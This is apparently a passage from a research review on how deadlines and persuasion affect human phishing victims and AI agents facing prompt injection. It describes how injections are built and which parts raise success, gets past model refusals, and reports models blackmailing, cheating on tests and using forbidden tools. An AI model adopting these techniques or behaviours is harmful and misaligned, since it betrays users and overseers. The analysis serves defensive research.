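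A newer analysis found that falling for one simulated phishing email can make people slightly more likely to fall for the next, even though they are shown a training page after the first. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, examined 17 simulated campaigns that a university sent to 19,341 staff and faculty between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for people who had not clicked. Most of this gap exists because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for such differences, Hydari and colleagues estimated that a click, together with the training page that followed it, raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

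The increase was larger when the email that deceived the person was urgent. Hydari and colleagues suggest that clicking felt harmless because it only led to a friendly page. They could not test this directly, since the university did not assign training at random and sent everyone who clicked to a page. They also found that the increase almost disappeared when the page explained the emotions or mental shortcuts behind the mistake and urged people to report suspicious emails. But pages with that explanation appeared only after emails that appealed to curiosity, and clicks on such emails were less likely to lead to another click anyway. The emails, rather than the pages, may therefore explain the better results.

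### Why other studies found larger benefits

Several studies support training. In *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti-Phishing Training*, Kumaraguru and Sheng (2008) tested an embedded training system called PhishGuru on employees of a Portuguese company and concluded that its laboratory success carried over to a real workplace. According to a summary from Tel Aviv University, Hillman (2023) reported that simulated emails and training reduced clicks at an Israeli institution with about 5,000 employees. Tóth and colleagues sent emails to 20 European companies. They found no effect of urgency, but successful deceptions fell by half within six months of continuous training.

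These three studies followed failure rates over time without a proper untrained group, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from training. In the trial by Caputo and colleagues, 60% of employees clicked on the first email and only 32% on the second. Untrained people improved about as much as trained people, probably because the first email appeared to come from inside the organisation and the second from outside. Without a control group, the training would have appeared to cut failures almost in half. Failure rates in Tóth and colleagues' study varied widely between templates, so a change in the mix of emails could have produced a similar fall.

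Hossein Siadati and colleagues handled this problem better in 2017. They analysed eight months of embedded training at a company whose 19,000 employees received lures chosen at random from a set of 26. Using a statistical model, they concluded that the training helped people recognise persuasive phishing emails. This result deserves more weight than a simple comparison of early and late failure rates. But the company had not assigned the training at random, so employees with more training may have differed from the others in ways the model did not include.

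Laboratory studies have found clearer benefits, partly because their participants actually take the training. Volunteers in one study spent 15 minutes on it. These studies show that people can learn to recognise phishing and remember the lesson for at least several days. But many participants were students who only imagined how they would treat an email, and they had no other work to finish.

The choice of measure matters too. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies of cybersecurity training in general and expressed the results as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation:

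d = (average with training − average without training) / standard deviation

Training had an effect size (d) of 1.02 on knowledge, attitudes and similar outcomes, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 85% of untrained people. For behaviour, d was 0.36 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.80), which would put the average trained person ahead of about 64%. The interval includes both no effect and a large benefit, so the evidence on behaviour is uncertain and does not prove that training fails. According to a summary by Leiden Security and Global Affairs, 48 of the studies measured things like knowledge and intentions and 33 measured behaviour, some of them through self-reports. Because more studies measured knowledge and intentions than behaviour, the research as a whole will make training look more protective than it is.

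### Why training falls short

Embedded training reaches few people at a time because it teaches only those who click on a simulated phishing email. In a typical month at UC San Diego Health, about 10% of employees clicked, but many of the other 90% also needed a lesson. The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth, and hundreds of people avoided seven emails in a row before falling for the last one. Avoiding one phishing email is therefore weak evidence that someone can do without training.

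It is unclear whether extra training helps the people who fail phishing simulations most often. William Gordon and colleagues (2019) studied employees of a US healthcare system who had failed at least five simulations in two years and then had to take an intensive course. Over the next five simulations, these employees still failed more often than their coworkers. The course may still have helped, because Gordon and colleagues compared them with people who had a better record from the start.

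Most people who reach a lesson barely look at it. More than half of the training sessions at UC San Diego Health ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Fatigue is probably not the cause, since people completed 23% of their first sessions and 24% of later ones. Grant Ho told the University of Chicago that employees treat security as a secondary goal, so it is not surprising that they try to leave quickly. But several people in Caputo and colleagues' trial closed the training page at once because they feared it was part of the attack.

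Training might work if people paid attention to it. Among employees who were sent to an interactive exercise, those who had completed one had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who had not, but people who finish may be more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues argue against this explanation because people who completed a page of tips did not do better afterwards, although careful people should have been overrepresented among them too. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because finishing the exercise meant answering every question and may have taken more motivation than finishing the page of tips, which only meant reaching a button at the bottom. To test whether completing the exercise helps, an experiment would have to get a random group to complete it.

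The benefit also fades. In studies that Ho and colleagues reviewed, people's scores on security quizzes returned to their earlier level four or five months after training, and in one case after a single month. This may explain some of the disagreement between trials. Kumaraguru's group found that embedded training still helped after 28 days, whereas Caputo and colleagues waited about 90 days and found no benefit. The Swiss employees who benefited from reminders got three emails in six weeks, while those in the 15-month trial got eight emails over more than a year. But more frequent training probably isn't a full solution, because UC San Diego Health sent an email every month and gained only 1.7 points.

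Finally, people often fail to apply what they learned to an email with a new story. At UC San Diego Health, the failure rate on a stolen-password email was about 1.1% for the trained groups and 3.4% for the control group. On a vacation policy email, which contained no threat or deadline, it ranged from 29.9% to 32.0% across the trained groups and was 31.0% for the control group. Lack of transfer cannot be the whole explanation, though, because people were most likely to repeat a mistake when the lesson should have been easiest to apply. Hydari and colleagues found that an earlier click raised the chance of another by 11.1 percentage points when the next email used exactly the same persuasion cues, and by only 4.1 points when it shared none.

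Some people in Caputo and colleagues' trial had a habit that protected them even if they didn't recognise a phishing email. The first email asked employees to confirm a change to their timecards through a link. Most of the interviewed employees who remembered this email and had never clicked said they ignored the link and opened the timecard website themselves to check whether they needed to do anything.

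## Why would an AI agent respond to a claimed deadline?

An AI agent may respond to a claimed deadline because it learned from human writing how people react to urgent requests, or because the deadline makes a request look like part of its work. Experiments support both explanations better than the idea that urgent wording only makes an instruction stand out. But most of these experiments studied pressure from a user or from the task itself, so they provide only indirect evidence about deadlines in planted text.

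A deadline in an email cannot rush an agent in the way it rushes a person. The operator sets how many tokens (words or parts of words) a language model may write before it acts, and an email that demands an answer within the hour does not change that limit. The five-minute limit that slightly worsened people's judgement of emails in Jones and colleagues' experiment has no direct counterpart for an agent. An agent may still act as if it were short of time, for example by changing a supplier's bank details without looking up an earlier invoice, but only the wording of the message can cause this.

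### Four possible explanations

An AI agent may respond to a claimed deadline because of the first stage of its model's training, in which the model learns to predict text written mostly by people. In that text, people often hurry or skip checks after an urgent request, and a model that predicts it well may learn to behave the same way. If imitation is the cause, other human persuasion tactics should also work on models, and a deadline should have some effect even when it is unrelated to the agent's task.

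An agent may also respond to a claimed deadline because it was trained to be helpful. After the first stage of training, developers train the model to be useful, partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. When an email claims that the next delivery will stop if the bank details are changed late, changing them can seem helpful to the user. If this explanation is right, the agent's response should depend more on the size of the threatened loss, and on whether the user would suffer it, than on the deadline itself.

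A deadline may also make a request seem part of the task. When the user has asked the agent to prepare this afternoon's payment run, a supplier's claim that its payment details must change before the run appears relevant. If this explanation is right, the same deadline would have less effect on an agent that is only summarizing the inbox.

Finally, urgent wording may affect an agent only as emphasis, the way capital letters do. If so, other kinds of emphasis should work as well as a deadline, and it should not matter whether the deadline is in an hour or next month.

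Damianakis and Psounis distinguish between the instruction itself, its apparent source and the reason to comply. A deadline could change several of these, so more than one explanation can be true of the same message.

### A countdown in a persuasion experiment

The broadest test of human persuasion tactics on recent models supports imitation as the explanation, although it cannot rule out helpfulness. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of Cialdini's principles, and Cialdini worked on the study. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances. All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

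For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a similar control prompt that did not. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of 3 models, 6 substances, 7 principles and 2 prompt types, for a total of 126,000. Another language model rated each answer as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings agreed well with those of two people. Average compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

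| Principle | What the persuasive prompt changed in the published example | Control | Persuasive | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model had already answered an easier, related request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | The person asking was a sister, not a stranger | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | Other students were said to look for different methods | 57% | 76% | 19 |
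| Authority | A famous chemist asked, not a stranger | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | A system was about to restart | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | The user praised the model's explanations | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | The user had copied out some notes by hand for the model | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Despite its name, the scarcity condition tested a time limit. The published example looks like a request from one computer program to another. The persuasive version added a countdown of about 82 seconds and a status field indicating that the system was restarting. It contained no plea, explicit threat or label of importance, so emphasis is unlikely to explain the 9-point rise.

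The time limit may not explain the whole rise. The control prompt in the example had no status field, so adding one may have made the imaginary program look more realistic. A control with a field showing normal operation would have avoided this problem. The setting of the request also seems to matter more than the countdown. Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57% across the principles, even though the models and substances were the same, and that gap is about four times the effect of the countdown.

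All seven principles raised compliance in all three models, as we would expect if the models imitate people, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. But the principles' order of effectiveness only partly matches that in people. In Parsons and colleagues' role-play, consistency and reciprocity were the most effective principles in phishing emails, whereas in the models commitment (another name for consistency) came first and reciprocity tied for last. This mismatch is only weak evidence against imitation, because Meincke and colleagues warn that the effects depend heavily on how they worded each principle.

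Meincke and colleagues say they do not know exactly why persuasion works on models. They think the most plausible cause is training on human text combined with later training on human ratings, which rewards polite and cooperative answers. Their experiment cannot separate the two effects because all three models had both kinds of training. Running the same prompts on a model that has only learned to predict text would help separate them.

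In this study, the user did the persuading, and the experiment measured how often persuasion overcame a refusal. This is closer to jailbreaking than to prompt injection, so the 9 points are not an estimate of the effect of a planted deadline.

### Deadlines that belong to the task

Agents also break rules more often when the pressure comes from their own assignment. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one forbidden. In one scenario, the forbidden tool got access to logs by forcibly raising the agent's privileges. The instructions named the forbidden tool and described the harm it would cause. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agent was told the error was not its fault.

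The agent then received up to 12 messages that applied one kind of pressure with increasing intensity. The benchmark combines 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tasks. Without any pressure messages, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios on average. By the end of the messages, they had used it in 46.9%.

Time pressure was no more effective than the other kinds.

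| Kind of pressure | Average use of the forbidden tool |
|---|---|
| Financial losses | 49.0% |
| Weaker monitoring of the agent | 48.2% |
| Shortage of computing resources | 48.2% |
| Time | 46.4% |
| Threats to the agent's own future | 45.3% |
| Offers of more power | 42.8% |

The rate varied much more between models than between kinds of pressure. Under time pressure, it ranged from 12.6% for OpenAI's o3 to 81.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both, so these rates may not apply to current models.

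These results do not show the effect of a deadline alone. As the deadline in the time messages shrank from over six months to under an hour, the predicted loss from delay grew, managers demanded more frequent updates, and the senders changed from automated notifications to senior executives. The experiment therefore cannot test the prediction that helpfulness makes the threatened loss matter more than the deadline.

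The agents also had more opportunities to break the rule under pressure. They had up to 12 turns before the first pressure message and up to 156 turns in total, and a single use of the forbidden tool at any point counted as a violation. Some of the rise in violations may therefore come from repeated failure with the safe tool. The similar rates for six very different kinds of pressure also suggest this, since weaker monitoring and a closer deadline have little in common except that the task remained unfinished. However, some models usually broke the rule immediately after a pressure message, as GPT-4o did in more than 90% of its violations. A comparison with agents that received 12 neutral reminders would show how much the pressure itself contributed.

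The agents' own explanations fit the idea that they were trying to finish the task. Sehwag and colleagues used a language model to sort the reasons that agents gave for using the forbidden tool. The most common reason was that the action was necessary to reach the objective, though agents based on almost every model also cited the pressure. When asked directly, the models answered in over 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the tool, so ignorance of the rule does not explain why they used it.

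The deadline did not reduce the agents' computation in this experiment either, because they had up to 12 turns at every level of pressure. But the messages came from inside the agent's own organisation, and the task was real within the simulation. An attacker lacks a manager's authority and has to make a false deadline seem equally relevant.

### Representations of desperation inside a model

Researchers have also looked for the effects of pressure inside a model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words and recorded the activity of its network as it processed them. For each emotion, they then calculated a direction in that activity, called an emotion vector:

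desperate vector = average activity for desperate stories − average activity across all emotions

The researchers also removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral text. Increasing the network's activity along the desperate vector makes the model more likely to output words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". The vector is a pattern of activity associated with the concept of desperation, and the researchers make no claim about whether the model feels desperate.

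The vectors respond to more than alarming words. When Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model almost identical messages about taking a painkiller, changing only the dose, activity along the "afraid" vector rose as the dose became dangerous. If models process deadlines in a similar way, "in one hour" and "next month" could have different effects in otherwise identical messages, and emphasis would not explain the difference.

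In a simulated office, the "desperate" vector became more active when time was short. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the same research, describes an email assistant that learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The vector's activity peaked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does.

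To test whether the vector affected the choice, the researchers added it to the network's activity, a technique called steering. Adding the desperate vector increased blackmail, and adding the calm vector reduced it. Steering had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks that the model could not solve honestly. In one of these tasks, the model had to write a function that met an impossible speed requirement. Without steering, activity along the desperate vector rose after each failed attempt and fell once a cheating solution passed the tests.

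These experiments are the best evidence for imitation, because the vectors come largely from the first stage of training, although later training changes how strongly they respond. Steering towards desperation sometimes increased cheating while the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so the reasons agents gave in PropensityBench may leave out part of the cause.

It is less clear that an attacker's email would have this effect. The vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current passage, which may be someone else's. In the office simulation, the desperate vector was active first while the model read another person's desperate emails, and only later while it planned its own response. The model might therefore represent a supplier as frantic without becoming more likely to comply. The experiments did not compare an injection with and without a deadline, so they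 cannot settle this.

Two papers question how closely the comparison with human emotion holds. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the vectors change a model's output without the shifts in attention, decision speed and motivation that define emotion in living beings. If so, the explanation that urgency distracts people from signs of fraud may not apply to models. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) found that simple word co-occurrence statistics could identify emotions in text almost as well after every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym was removed. Identifying emotions is therefore weak evidence that a model represents them as concepts. Word statistics do not explain the steering results, however, and the painkiller test is harder to explain by vocabulary because only a number changed.

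### Relevance to the task and the apparent sender

Some agents follow planted text because they mistake it for a step in the user's task. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to collect negative restaurant reviews. An attacker had replaced four reviews with a notice asking readers to accept new terms. The model reasoned that it had to click the notice to see the full reviews, so it clicked. On a related task, it resisted an injection with a different framing. The notice contained no deadline. The researchers selected the case as an illustration, so it shows that this mistake can happen but not how often.

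*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) concludes that reasoning agents decide whether to follow an injection while they reason, not when they read it. A false reason, such as a claimed deadline, therefore has time to influence the decision. The deadline may also work by adding emphasis, because an instruction that stands out may be more likely to come up in the reasoning.

*ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) more directly compares injections that press the agent to act quickly with injections that only present the action as important. The urgent injections clearly outperformed the others in AgentDojo, but their advantage was much smaller in InjecAgent. The AgentDojo result would be unexpected if urgency only added emphasis, although the researchers caution that their experiments do not identify a single mechanism.

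Urgency might also work by making injected text seem to come from the user. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge the source of text mainly by how it sounds and much less by its role label. To measure how strongly a model represents text as coming from the user, they trained a classifier on the model's internal activity as it processed the same passages under different labels, such as user and tool. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, they kept the malicious command the same and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the model represented the command least strongly as the user's, and 70% of the time when it did so most strongly.

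Users and managers often set deadlines, so a deadline could make planted text sound more like it came from one of them. If so, it might matter little whether the deadline is plausible. In a related attack, Ye and colleagues planted text that imitated the model's own reasoning, and absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). Keeping the argument but changing the style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. An implausible deadline may be less effective in a supplier's email, which does not normally sound like a model's reasoning. The researchers did not test urgent wording, and it is not known whether a deadline would make an injection more effective if it already sounds like the user.

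## Do deadlines and pretexts make injections succeed more often?

In controlled tests, urgent wording and pretexts have both made injections succeed more often, sometimes at least twice as often. But urgent wording has not consistently worked better than other kinds of persuasion, and its effect varies with the model and with how well the message fits the user's task. None of these tests added only a deadline to a realistic email, such as the supplier's request for new bank details, so the size of a deadline's own effect is still uncertain.

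### Adding urgency to a bare command

Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing urgency by itself in *Log-To-Leak*. They attacked agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets outside services offer tools to an agent. Each tool has a written description, which the agent reads to decide which tools to call. In this attack, the owner of one service hides a command in a tool description to make the agent call an extra "logging" tool after it finishes the user's task. The logging tool gives the attacker the user's request and the results. Damianakis and Psounis count such descriptions among the channels with no authority.

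Hu and colleagues built the injected text from up to four parts. The command names the logging tool, and the trigger sets when in the task the agent should call it. The justification is a pretext that gives a formal reason for the call, such as compliance with a policy. Pressure is wording that insists on the call, and the researchers tried five kinds: urgency, obligation, a ban on skipping the step, repetition and an appeal to policy. They then had GPT-4o carry out tasks on the software platform GitHub with different combinations of these parts in the tool description.

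| Parts of the injected text | Best attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Command only | 12.4% |
| Command and trigger | 26.0% |
| Command and pressure (urgency) | 27.1% |
| Command and justification (compliance) | 29.8% |
| Command, justification and pressure | 34.3% |
| Command, trigger and justification | 57.6% |
| Command, trigger and pressure | 62.4% |
| All four parts | 66.8% |

Adding urgency to the bare command more than doubled the success rate, from 12.4% to 27.1%. But adding a trigger or a justification raised it about as much, without any claim that time was short. Perhaps almost any sensible addition makes a bare command look more like ordinary documentation. The experiment did not include a neutral clause of similar length, which would have tested this.

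The larger combinations show how the parts work together. The researchers' results include four pairs of combinations that differ only in whether pressure is present, and the average rise across them is:

average effect of pressure = (14.7 + 36.4 + 4.5 + 9.2) / 4 = 16.2 points

The same calculation gives 15 points for a justification and 27 points for a trigger, which is a plain statement of when to act within the task. The trigger was therefore the most useful addition. Unlike a deadline, it does not claim that anything will happen if the agent is late.

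Pressure and justification also seem to partly substitute for each other. When the text already had a trigger, adding pressure raised success by 36 points without a justification but by only 9 points with one. Adding a justification raised it by 32 points without pressure and by 4 points with it. If this holds for email, a deadline would add less to a message that already has a convincing story. However, these figures are for pressure in general. The paper identifies urgency as the best kind of pressure only for the version with no trigger or justification, and the pressure in its standard template is a ban on skipping the step, not a deadline.

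The comparison has two other weaknesses. First, the table gives only the best variant's result for each combination, which exaggerates the effect, because one of the five kinds of pressure would come out ahead by chance even if all were equally effective. Second, Hu and colleagues tested only three wordings of each variant, and small changes in wording had large effects. For the strongest variants with only a command and a trigger, the standard deviation across the three wordings was 14 to 18 points, so the differences between 26.0%, 27.1% and 29.8% are far too small to rank the three additions.

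Better wording also makes little difference to an agent that already follows nearly every injection. Across 18 working combinations of model and service, the full four-part text did better than a simpler injection in 13 and slightly worse in 5. In the main experiment on GitHub tasks, GPT-4o followed the simpler injection in 38% of runs and the four-part text in 63%. Claude Sonnet 4 followed both in more than 99%, so no deadline could have raised its rate noticeably. A test of urgency is therefore most informative when the same injection without urgency succeeds only some of the time.

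### Urgency compared with other persuasion

Han and colleagues directly compared urgent wording with other persuasive wording. Their attacker can read an earlier conversation between the user and the agent but cannot change it. The attacker picks a detail from the conversation, such as a failed transfer, and cites it in one planted message as a reason for the unauthorised action.

The researchers wrote this message in several ways. A "strategic" version presents the action as important, and a "time-sensitive" version uses the detail to press for prompt action. A "critical" version adds a claimed consequence or responsibility, so that the action seems both urgent and important. The researchers compared each version with a plain reference message on the same cases, and calculated the change in success as:

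change = (cases where only the persuasive version succeeded − cases where only the reference succeeded) / all cases

For the time-sensitive version in AgentDojo, this is (20 − 9) / 74, or 14.9 percentage points.

| Version | Change in AgentDojo, 74 cases (95% interval) | Change in InjecAgent, 198 cases (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | −1.4 points (−14.9 to 13.5) | +39.9 points (32.8 to 47.0) |
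| Time-sensitive | +14.9 points (1.4 to 28.4) | +44.4 points (37.4 to 51.5) |
| Critical | +1.4 points (−12.2 to 16.2) | +46.5 points (39.4 to 53.5) |

These changes could come from the wording, the detail cited from the conversation, or both, because the reference message cited no such detail. Comparing the three persuasive versions with each other is fairer, since all of them had a detail to use. In AgentDojo, the time-sensitive version succeeded in 12 more cases than the strategic version (16 points) and 10 more than the critical version (14 points). In InjecAgent, it succeeded in 9 more cases than the strategic version but 4 fewer than the critical version, and both differences were under 5 points.

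The AgentDojo result is the best evidence that urgency can outperform other persuasion, but it depends on about a dozen cases. It is also hard to interpret, because the critical version presented the action as urgent too, yet gained almost nothing in AgentDojo. Either the claimed consequence cancelled the benefit of urgency, perhaps by making the message look suspicious, or something else in the time-sensitive messages explains their success. The critical version's weak result also gives little support to the idea that agents respond to deadlines mainly because they are trained to be helpful, since the claimed consequence should then have made the message more effective.

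The advantage of urgency also differed between models. Han and colleagues tested two models with three ways of choosing the detail.

| Model | How the attacker chose the detail | Reference | Strategic | Time-sensitive | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | At random | 16.8% | 27.6% | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | An event concerning the user | 24.4% | 38.1% | 37.5% | 50.4% |
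| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | An event in the task | 16.8% | 42.4% | 84.0% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | At random | 18.9% | 49.5% | 37.9% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | An event concerning the user | 21.1% | 46.3% | 42.1% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | An event in the task | 15.8% | 45.3% | 44.2% | 46.3% |

With the Qwen model, urgent wording about an event in the task succeeded twice as often as either of the other two persuasive versions. With the DeepSeek model, urgent wording was the least effective of the three in every row, although it still succeeded at least about twice as often as the reference. Testing only one of these models would have given a misleading answer about urgency in general.

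Another set of results for the DeepSeek model allows a better comparison, because the plain messages included the same detail as the persuasive ones. It covers 272 messages that cite six kinds of detail. Overall, the plain messages succeeded 19% of the time, the time-sensitive ones 43%, the critical ones 46% and the strategic ones 48%. With the detail held constant, urgent wording more than doubled the success rate, but presenting the action as merely important worked at least as well. Han and colleagues caution that their design cannot fully separate a message's meaning from its style and format, so part of each rise may come from features that all three persuasive versions share.

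The paper's abstract reports an attack success rate of 67.4% in AgentDojo, but this seems to be an error. The main results table gives the attack success rate as 33.8% and lists 67.4% as utility under attack. The conversations were also artificial, because another language model wrote each one as a five-message exchange.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* places urgency in the middle of a wider range of persuasion tactics. The benchmark uses copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. An attacker plants a message with a button or link in text that an outsider could edit, such as a review or an event description, and succeeds if the agent clicks it. The researchers combined 18 user tasks with Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion and five techniques for manipulating language models, such as inserting false reasoning steps.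 They ran all 630 combinations once on each of six models from 2025, for 3,780 runs.

The paper gives each principle's share of all successful attacks. Each principle appeared in 540 runs, so its success rate is its number of successes divided by 540.

| Principle | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof | 172 | 31.9% |
| Consistency | 170 | 31.5% |
| Reciprocity | 134 | 24.8% |
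| Scarcity | 130 | 24.1% |
| Authority | 130 | 24.1% |
| Liking | 113 | 20.9% |
| Unity | 99 | 18.3% |
| All | 948 | 25.1% |

The paper's example of scarcity says that access is limited and will soon expire, so it includes a time limit. Scarcity's success rate of 24.1% is practically the same as the average, given a margin of error of nearly 4 points. TRAP did not test the same messages without persuasion, though. Scarcity would be highly effective if those messages had succeeded 10% of the time, and counterproductive if they had succeeded 30% of the time. The results only show that scarcity did worse than social proof and consistency in these particular wordings.

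The principles also rank differently in other experiments. Unity, an appeal to a shared identity, came last here but second when Meincke and colleagues tried to persuade models to answer objectionable requests. Social proof came first here but was among the least successful principles in Parsons and colleagues' phishing role-play with people. Such large differences suggest that wording and setting matter more than any fixed ranking of principles, so it is risky to generalize from one scarcity message to deadlines.

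The form of the attack mattered more than the manipulation technique. In a controlled comparison on one email task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 clicked 46% of planted buttons but only 6% of planted links, and Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked 66% of the buttons and 9% of the links. Of the manipulation techniques, commands to ignore earlier instructions succeeded least often, in about 15% of 756 runs, compared with about 30% for false reasoning steps.

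### Pretexts and fit with the user's task

Injections seem to succeed more often when they give the agent a reason to comply, even one that has nothing to do with time. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested four framings of a malicious instruction on GPT-4o-mini, keeping the attacker's target and the required action the same across framings. In each of 20 office scenarios, such as looking up meetings or summarizing a file, the first tool's output contained the injection.

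| Framing | What the framing added | Successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A plain instruction | 5 (25%) |
| Helpful | A claim that the action would make the answer more complete | 11 (55%) |
| Authority | Labels of official importance or commands to override | 12 (60%) |
| Persona | A claim that the agent was in a special mode that required the action | 15 (75%) |

The helpful framing is the closest to a pretext, because it gives an ordinary reason for sharing the information. It succeeded in six more scenarios than the neutral framing, but with so few scenarios the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11 on Fisher's exact test). Rashidi compared each framing only with the authority framing and reports no statistically significant differences. The largest gap was between the neutral and persona framings, and it is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.004 on the same test).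 Framing probably mattered for this model, but the experiment is too small to measure how much.

The study does not show whether urgency would have helped the injections succeed. Rashidi describes the authority framing as "authority/urgency", but none of the published examples sets a deadline. They label the message as an important system notice or tell the agent to override its instructions.

The choice of model and the position of the injection affected success at least as much as the framing did. With the authority framing, GPT-4o-mini followed the injection in 12 of 20 scenarios and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it in none, partly because Claude Haiku answered 9 of the 20 requests without calling any tool and so never read the injection. When Rashidi moved the injection from the first tool's output to the second, success against GPT-4o-mini fell from 60% to 20%, mainly because the agent often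 finished its task without calling the second tool and so never read the injection.

A reason may work better when it refers to what the user asked for. TRAP tested this by changing at most 20% of the text in injections for two tasks. For example, the original message offered access to unspecified content, while the tailored one offered the details of the meeting the user had asked about. On the calendar task, the tailored injections succeeded in 39 of 210 runs (18.6%), up from 7 (3.3%). On the food delivery task, they succeeded in 35 of 210 runs (16.7%), up from 14 (6.7%).

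These relative increases are large for such a small change, but inconsistent. For DeepSeek-R1, tailoring raised success from 9% to 43% on the calendar task but lowered it slightly on the food delivery task. Across both tasks, GPT-5 followed only one more injection with tailoring than without. The researchers say they chose the two most vulnerable tasks, yet the success rates without tailoring were far below the benchmark's average of 25%, so it is unclear how representative the tasks are. They also warn against generalizing from this small sample.

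Han and colleagues' AgentDojo results give another estimate of how much a relevant detail adds to an injection's success rate. In one comparison without defenses, their default injection succeeded 24.6% of the time. Citing a detail from the conversation raised this to 29.5%, persuasive wording without a detail raised it to 38.0%, and both together raised it to 44.6%. The detail therefore added about 5 to 7 percentage points, and the wording added about 13 to 15. The paper gives no case counts or margins of error, and the wording effect combines different kinds of persuasion. Still, the comparison suggests that persuasive wording helps even an attacker who knows nothing about the conversation.

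Asserting that an instruction is relevant is probably not enough to make an injection succeed more often. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested this on Jev, a commercial model that writes no text. Jev receives a description of a situation and a fixed list of actions, then selects one and reports a probability for each. Wu and Lim adapted 510 InjecAgent cases so that Jev had to choose its next action just after a tool returned the attacker's text. They introduced the attacker's instruction with a phrase that described it as additional, related or directly related material.

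Calling the material directly related raised the average probability of the attacker's action by only 0.3 percentage points over the neutral phrase, and calling it just "related" lowered the probability by about the same amount. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect below 2 points would be too small to matter in practice. Tailoring had a different result in TRAP, where the injected text mentioned a specific part of the user's task. The two systems are too different for a direct comparison, but an agent may respond much more to details that fit its task than to a general claim of relevance.

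Fit with the task may also explain why urgency was so effective in one of Han and colleagues' tests. Time-sensitive messages succeeded against the Qwen model 84% of the time when they used events from a task in the conversation, but half as often when they used randomly chosen details. Similarly, phishing emails that match people's work tend to deceive them more often. Against the DeepSeek model, however, using events from the task raised the success rate only from 38% to 44%.

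### Labels of importance and commands to override

Emphasis markers have a less consistent effect than pretexts, and sometimes weaken an injection. Wu and Lim separated a label of importance from a command to ignore previous instructions, which attackers often combine. They ran each version five times on every case, for 2,550 runs per version.

| Version | Times Jev selected the attacker's action | Change in average probability of that action |
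|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 51 (2.0%) | |
| Label of importance | 56 (2.2%) | −0.6 points |
| Command to ignore earlier instructions | 0 | −3.2 points |
| Both | 0 | not given |
| Natural, conversational wording | 34 (1.3%) | −0.6 points |

The command to ignore earlier instructions clearly backfired. The label of importance had almost no effect. It slightly lowered the average probability of the attacker's action, but Jev chose that action five more times with the label than without it. This can happen because Jev's choice changes only when the attacker's action overtakes the alternatives, so Jev can choose it in a few more close cases even as its average probability falls.

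Successful attacks were rare, which limits what this experiment can show about persuasion. These unoptimized attacks reliably succeeded only in cases where the attacker's goal, one of 30, was to dispatch emergency services. The emergency may have made the request more persuasive, but one goal is not enough to separate the effect of urgency from the effects of the request's other features. Jev also works very differently from an agent based on a language model, and no version of the attack included a deadline.

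Other experiments suggest that stock phrases make injections more successful against some models and less successful against others. InjecAgent's fixed opening, which combines both elements, helped against a GPT-4 agent but not against Claude 2. In Rashidi's study, similar phrases did much better than a neutral instruction against GPT-4o-mini. In TRAP, however, override commands were the least successful manipulation technique. Developers can train models to distrust familiar phrases, which may explain some of these differences. Deadlines have no fixed wording and appear in many legitimate emails, so they may be harder for a model to treat as a sign of attack, but none of these experiments tested this.

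### How little standard benchmarks test urgency

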